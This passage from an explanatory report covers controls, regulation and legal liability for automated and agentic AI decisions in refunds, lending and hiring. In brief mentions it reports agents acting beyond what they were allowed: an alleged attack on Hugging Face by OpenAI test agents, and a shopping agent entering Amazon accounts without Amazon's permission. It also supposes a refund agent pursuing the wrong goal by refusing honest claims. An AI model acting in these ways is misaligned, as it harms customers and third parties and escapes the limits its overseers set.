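The lower trigger detects the fault 1.4 days sooner. For each fault, this prevents about 14 wrongful refusals, saving $2,100 at $150 each. But it also causes ten more false alarms a year. If staff respond to each alarm by reviewing every claim for a day, the extra false alarms cost about $13,300 a year, so the lower trigger is worthwhile only if there are more than six such faults a year. If they instead check 50 recent refusals, at $200 per alarm, the extra false alarms cost $2,000 a year, and the lower trigger pays for itself with about one fault a year. This is a good reason to have a mild first response as well as a full stop.

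Delays can cost more than the faults they guard against. If a two-day hold drives away 1% of the 9,600 customers with valid claims each month, at a cost of $150 each, it costs about $173,000 a year. In the earlier example, the hold kept back 667 payments, saving $53,000 if all of them were wrong. Holding every payment would be worthwhile only if faults that serious happened more than three times a year. Holding only large payments, or those to new customers, would cost much less.

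Controls can remove the financial reason to automate. Tomašev and colleagues observe that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence tasks in critical fields may cost so much that it is cheaper to have a person do them.

### Rules for banks and trading firms

Established guidance covers statistical models better than it covers agents. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance, which replaced a 2011 version, advises banks to validate a model before first using it. A bank that urgently needs a model before it has been validated should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Banks should also compare a model's output with real outcomes, and have the model examined by experts independent enough to criticise it and influential enough to get it changed. The same principles apply to models bought from suppliers.

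The guidance is not binding, is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. If a bank ran the refund system, the guidance would probably cover a conventional fraud model but not the language model that reads the claims or the agent that pays them. The bank would have to choose its own controls for those. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other regulators, announced plans to ask banks for information about such systems.

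Trading firms have faced stricter requirements for longer. EU rules require them to limit the value and number of their automated orders, to be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately, and to set limits before deploying a new algorithm. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing for national supervisors in February because they had applied the rules differently in areas such as testing and checks before a trade. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that the briefing is not binding.

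Singapore's central bank has issued broader guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that they take effect in October 2027 and that the bank will consult further on agents that year. The controls on building, testing and running AI systems take effect in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. SAFR, by contrast, is a proposal and sets no regulatory expectations.

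### How strong the evidence for these controls is

Some of these controls need no trial to show that they can work. The 3/n rule is a mathematical result, and a cap that blocks payments above $200 necessarily limits the loss on any single payment to $200. A company still has to find out whether its cases are independent enough for the rule, whether its software enforces the cap, and how many valid claims the cap delays.

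Experiments have measured the effects of a few other controls, such as appointing a safety lead in a team of agents or making agents read their messages before they act. The tests used particular teams and tasks, so a retailer can't use the results to predict how many refund errors similar measures would prevent.

The argument for narrow permissions, delays, automatic stops, logs and practised fallbacks rests mainly on engineering judgement and on failures in which these controls were missing. The argument is strong where the mechanism is simple, such as a login without permission to delete a database. But case reports can't show how often these controls prevent losses, or which ones a company with a limited budget should buy first.

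Bengio and colleagues based their recommendations for agents on research, official guidance and developers' descriptions of their own practices. They treat independent adoption of the same practice as a sign of convergence, and call their findings exploratory. Agreement between companies is weaker evidence if the companies copied one another, just as agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models share errors.

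Their companion report also covers only malfunctioning, compromised or misused agents. It leaves out agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goal. For example, a refund system that saves money by refusing honest customers could stay within every payment cap, pass every permission check and never trigger a stop designed to catch overspending.

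## What the law requires and who is liable

The retailer's own controls may never help an honest customer whose claim the system refuses. Better accuracy reduces the number of these customers but does not help the rest. For important decisions, the law gives the person affected some further protection: notice that software was used, reasons for the decision, a way to contest it, a person who can change it, and a company that is liable for the harm.

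These protections depend on one another. Suppose a credit agency has recorded a repaid debt as unpaid, and a bank refuses the borrower a loan because of it. If the bank gives no reasons, she won't know there is a mistake to contest. Rights also help only the people who use them. According to the complaint in the lawsuit over nursing care, about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Most refunds are probably too small to fall under the special rules on automated decisions, so a customer denied an $80 refund has to rely on ordinary contract and consumer law. The special rules matter most for decisions about loans and jobs.

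### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may use such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

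In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Companies that sell scores had argued that only the bank made a decision, because it made the loan. Under that view, neither company would have to explain the result, since the bank often doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The same reasoning could apply inside a combined system, where an early model's score may determine the outcome before the last model acts.

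In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the check had used her data to reach its result. Giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

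In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clearer when companies may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that automation could become the default in credit and employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing article remains in force.

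The UK has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies there have been able to automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it.

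The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. It classes most AI used for credit scoring or hiring as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can override or stop them and stay alert to automation bias. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets their start at 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, this postponed them from August 2026 for uses including employment and credit assessment. A private company's system that is in service before the December 2027 start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, which gives lenders a reason to launch early. It may be hard to tell when small model updates add up to a significant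 change.

### American rules on credit, jobs and automated decisions

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, but older laws on credit and employment apply whether a person or a model decides. A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The lender must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under federal regulations, failing to reach the required score is not a specific enough reason.

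Federal employment law bars discrimination based on race, sex, religion, disability and, for people 40 or older, age. In some cases an applicant can win without proving intent, by showing that a screening method rejects people from a protected group far more often than others and that the employer can't justify the method. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. Since January 2026 Illinois has required employers to tell applicants and workers when they use AI in hiring and certain other job decisions.

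New rules from California's privacy regulator cover automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing. Companies that use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people beforehand, explain the logic on request and let people opt out, unless an exception applies, such as when the company offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

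Colorado passed a broader AI act in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. It applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

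Under this law a company must tell people beforehand that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The privacy group EPIC criticises the law for exempting many industries and for giving individuals no right to sue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

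### A loan refused on a supplier's score

Suppose a woman applies for a $15,000 loan from a bank that lends only to people who score at least 600. An outside credit agency scores her at 560 because it has recorded a repaid debt as unpaid, and the bank refuses her. The table shows what she could get in each place if she and the bank were both there.

| Rules | Status on 5 December 2026 | What she can get |
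|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| EU consumer credit directive | Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026 | An explanation and a review by the lender, even if software only assisted |
| AI Act duties for credit scoring | Start on 2 December 2027 | Nothing yet |
| UK data protection law | Changes in force since February 2026 | Much the same as under Article 22 |
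| US federal credit law | In force | Specific reasons, the agency's name and a way to dispute its data |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Starts on 1 January 2027 unless delayed | Notice, correction of data and, where reasonable, human review |
| California's privacy rules | Compliance required from 1 January 2027 | Probably little, because they exempt data covered by federal financial privacy law |

European and American law describe her refusal in almost opposite ways. In the EU, the agency has made an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on its score, whereas in the United States the bank's notice must state that the agency did not make the decision. Either approach could still help her find the mistake. She might learn from an EU explanation that her score would have been 640 without the unpaid debt. The American notice might list the debt as a reason, and she could then dispute it with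 the agency.

Correcting the record may not get her the loan. Colorado's law lets her correct facts, such as the debt, but does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She would still need the agency to recalculate her score, or the bank to reconsider her application. If the score was low because the model was badly designed, she would have no wrong fact to correct.

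### When a person's signature counts

Now suppose a loan officer signs the refusal. She sees only the score and a recommendation to refuse, has two minutes for each application, and may not lend to anyone scoring below 600. Her signature is unlikely to count as real human involvement in any jurisdiction. European regulators' guidance on Article 22 requires the involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

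A second officer reads the applicant's bank statements, notices that she has repaid the debt, and has the power to approve the loan. This is much closer to what the law requires. California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" similarly requires the reviewer to have training, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output".

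Under Article 22 and in California, real human involvement can take a decision outside the special rules for automated decisions, which gives a bank a reason to overstate how independent its reviewers are. In Colorado, the duties apply whenever the software's output materially influences the decision, even if a person makes the final choice. Colorado's approach seems better suited to combined systems because it doesn't depend on whether a person gave final approval.

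A bank can support its claim that officers were really involved in decisions with records of what they read, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the score. If officers approved only three of 2,000 applicants who scored below 600, they were probably just following the score. But they could also have overridden it rarely because it was good, so testing them on cases with planted mistakes would give better evidence. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A bank could therefore meet the legal conditions even if its trained, well-informed officers miss most of the model's mistakes, as many people do in experiments.

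### Companies that blame the software

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a refund agent that promises money.

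California has since written a similar principle into law. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a statute, in force since January 2026, under which a company that built, changed or used an AI system can't defend itself in court by blaming the AI. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, also holds companies responsible for tools they buy from others. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using suppliers' facial recognition software without properly testing its accuracy. The software had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, accepting a five-year ban on using such technology. Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, said in 2024 that there is "no AI exemption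 from the laws on the books". If an agent deceived customers, blaming it would probably work no better as a defence than blaming a supplier.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an alleged attack by 700 of the company's test agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. No court has yet tested the allegation.

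An agent can also create liability by accessing a website at its user's request. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from users' Amazon accounts, which it had accessed with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity's appeal was pending in June. A company that sends an agent to buy from suppliers' websites may therefore need the suppliers' permission too.

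### How liability divides among companies

Three companies may share responsibility for the refused loan: the developer of the underlying model, the supplier that used it to build a credit score, and the bank that chose the cut-off and acted on the result. The developer may have hidden a known weakness, the supplier may have used bad data, or the bank may have used a score designed for credit cards to assess business loans. The applicant sees only the refusal, so she may have to sue to find out which company was at fault.

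*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a supplier can be directly liable. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that it discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned, so the group could be very large. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

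Colorado's new law divides liability for discrimination according to each company's share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the company deploying its system used it as the developer intended or advertised, and only to the extent that the system materially influenced the decision. This can leave a victim without full compensation if one of the companies can't pay. If a court assigned 70% of the fault for an applicant's $100,000 loss to a bank and 30% to a bankrupt developer, the applicant might recover only $70,000. Some laws let a victim collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer, but Colorado's act doesn't add such a rule.

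Contracts can move some of the cost between companies. A bank might require its supplier to cover any damages caused by the score. But such terms don't bind consumers or regulators, according to lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS summarised. In Colorado, a term that protects a company from paying for its own unlawful discrimination is void, although the company can still buy insurance.

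The developer of a general-purpose language model is often harder to hold liable. Colorado's law excludes conversational technology if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. A bank that ignored those terms would probably bear the liability itself. Similarly, under the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a credit scorer takes on the supplier's duties. These rules put responsibility on the company that chose how to use the model, but they give the model's developer less reason to fix weaknesses that only it can see.

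### Negligence or strict liability

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, but under strict liability it pays for the harm even if it was careful. Suppose a landlord's software decides which repairs are urgent, and each urgent repair that it wrongly delays injures a tenant at a cost of $3,000. A check that costs $50,000 a year would prevent 20 injuries, or $60,000 of harm, so leaving it out would probably be negligent. With that check in place, 30 injuries a year remain, at a cost of $90,000. Another check would cost $50,000 and prevent only ten of them, or $30,000 of harm, so reasonable care doesn't require it. The tenants therefore bear the remaining $90,000 under negligence, while the landlord bears it under strict liability.

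The choice of rule also affects whether the landlord uses the software at all. Suppose the software saves $70,000 a year compared with having staff decide, and careful staff would cause either five or 40 injuries a year.

| | Staff would cause 5 injuries ($15,000) | Staff would cause 40 injuries ($120,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper choice, counting harm to tenants | Staff | Software |
| Landlord's choice under negligence | Software | Software |
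| Landlord's choice under strict liability for software only | Staff | Staff |
| Landlord's choice under strict liability for both | Staff | Software |

Negligence lets the landlord adopt software whose harm outweighs its savings. Strict liability for software alone can lead the landlord to go back to using staff who injure more people. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) makes a similar point, arguing that courts should apply negligence to machines that are safer than people, so as not to discourage their use. Strict liability for both software and staff leads the landlord to the right choice in each case, but it would require changing the law on human mistakes.

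Supporters of strict liability also argue that negligence is too hard to prove. An injured tenant knows nobody fixed her boiler, but she can't tell whether the cause was a weak model, a badly worded instruction or a message that one agent failed to read. Standards of care are also unsettled, and Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers warn that conduct that looks reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are settled. Supporters of a negligence standard can reply that courts could require companies to disclose their logs, or make them prove they took care, without making careful companies pay for every accident.

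The EU has adopted parts of both approaches. Its new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in other AI cases. The GDPR takes a middle course. The person must prove a breach of data protection law and the damage, and the company must then prove that it was not responsible.

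Whichever side of this dispute is right, the woman who was refused a loan would not gain much. The product liability directive covers injury, damaged property and some lost data, but not purely financial losses, and negligence law in many countries seldom compensates for those either. Her best claims are under data protection, credit and discrimination law.
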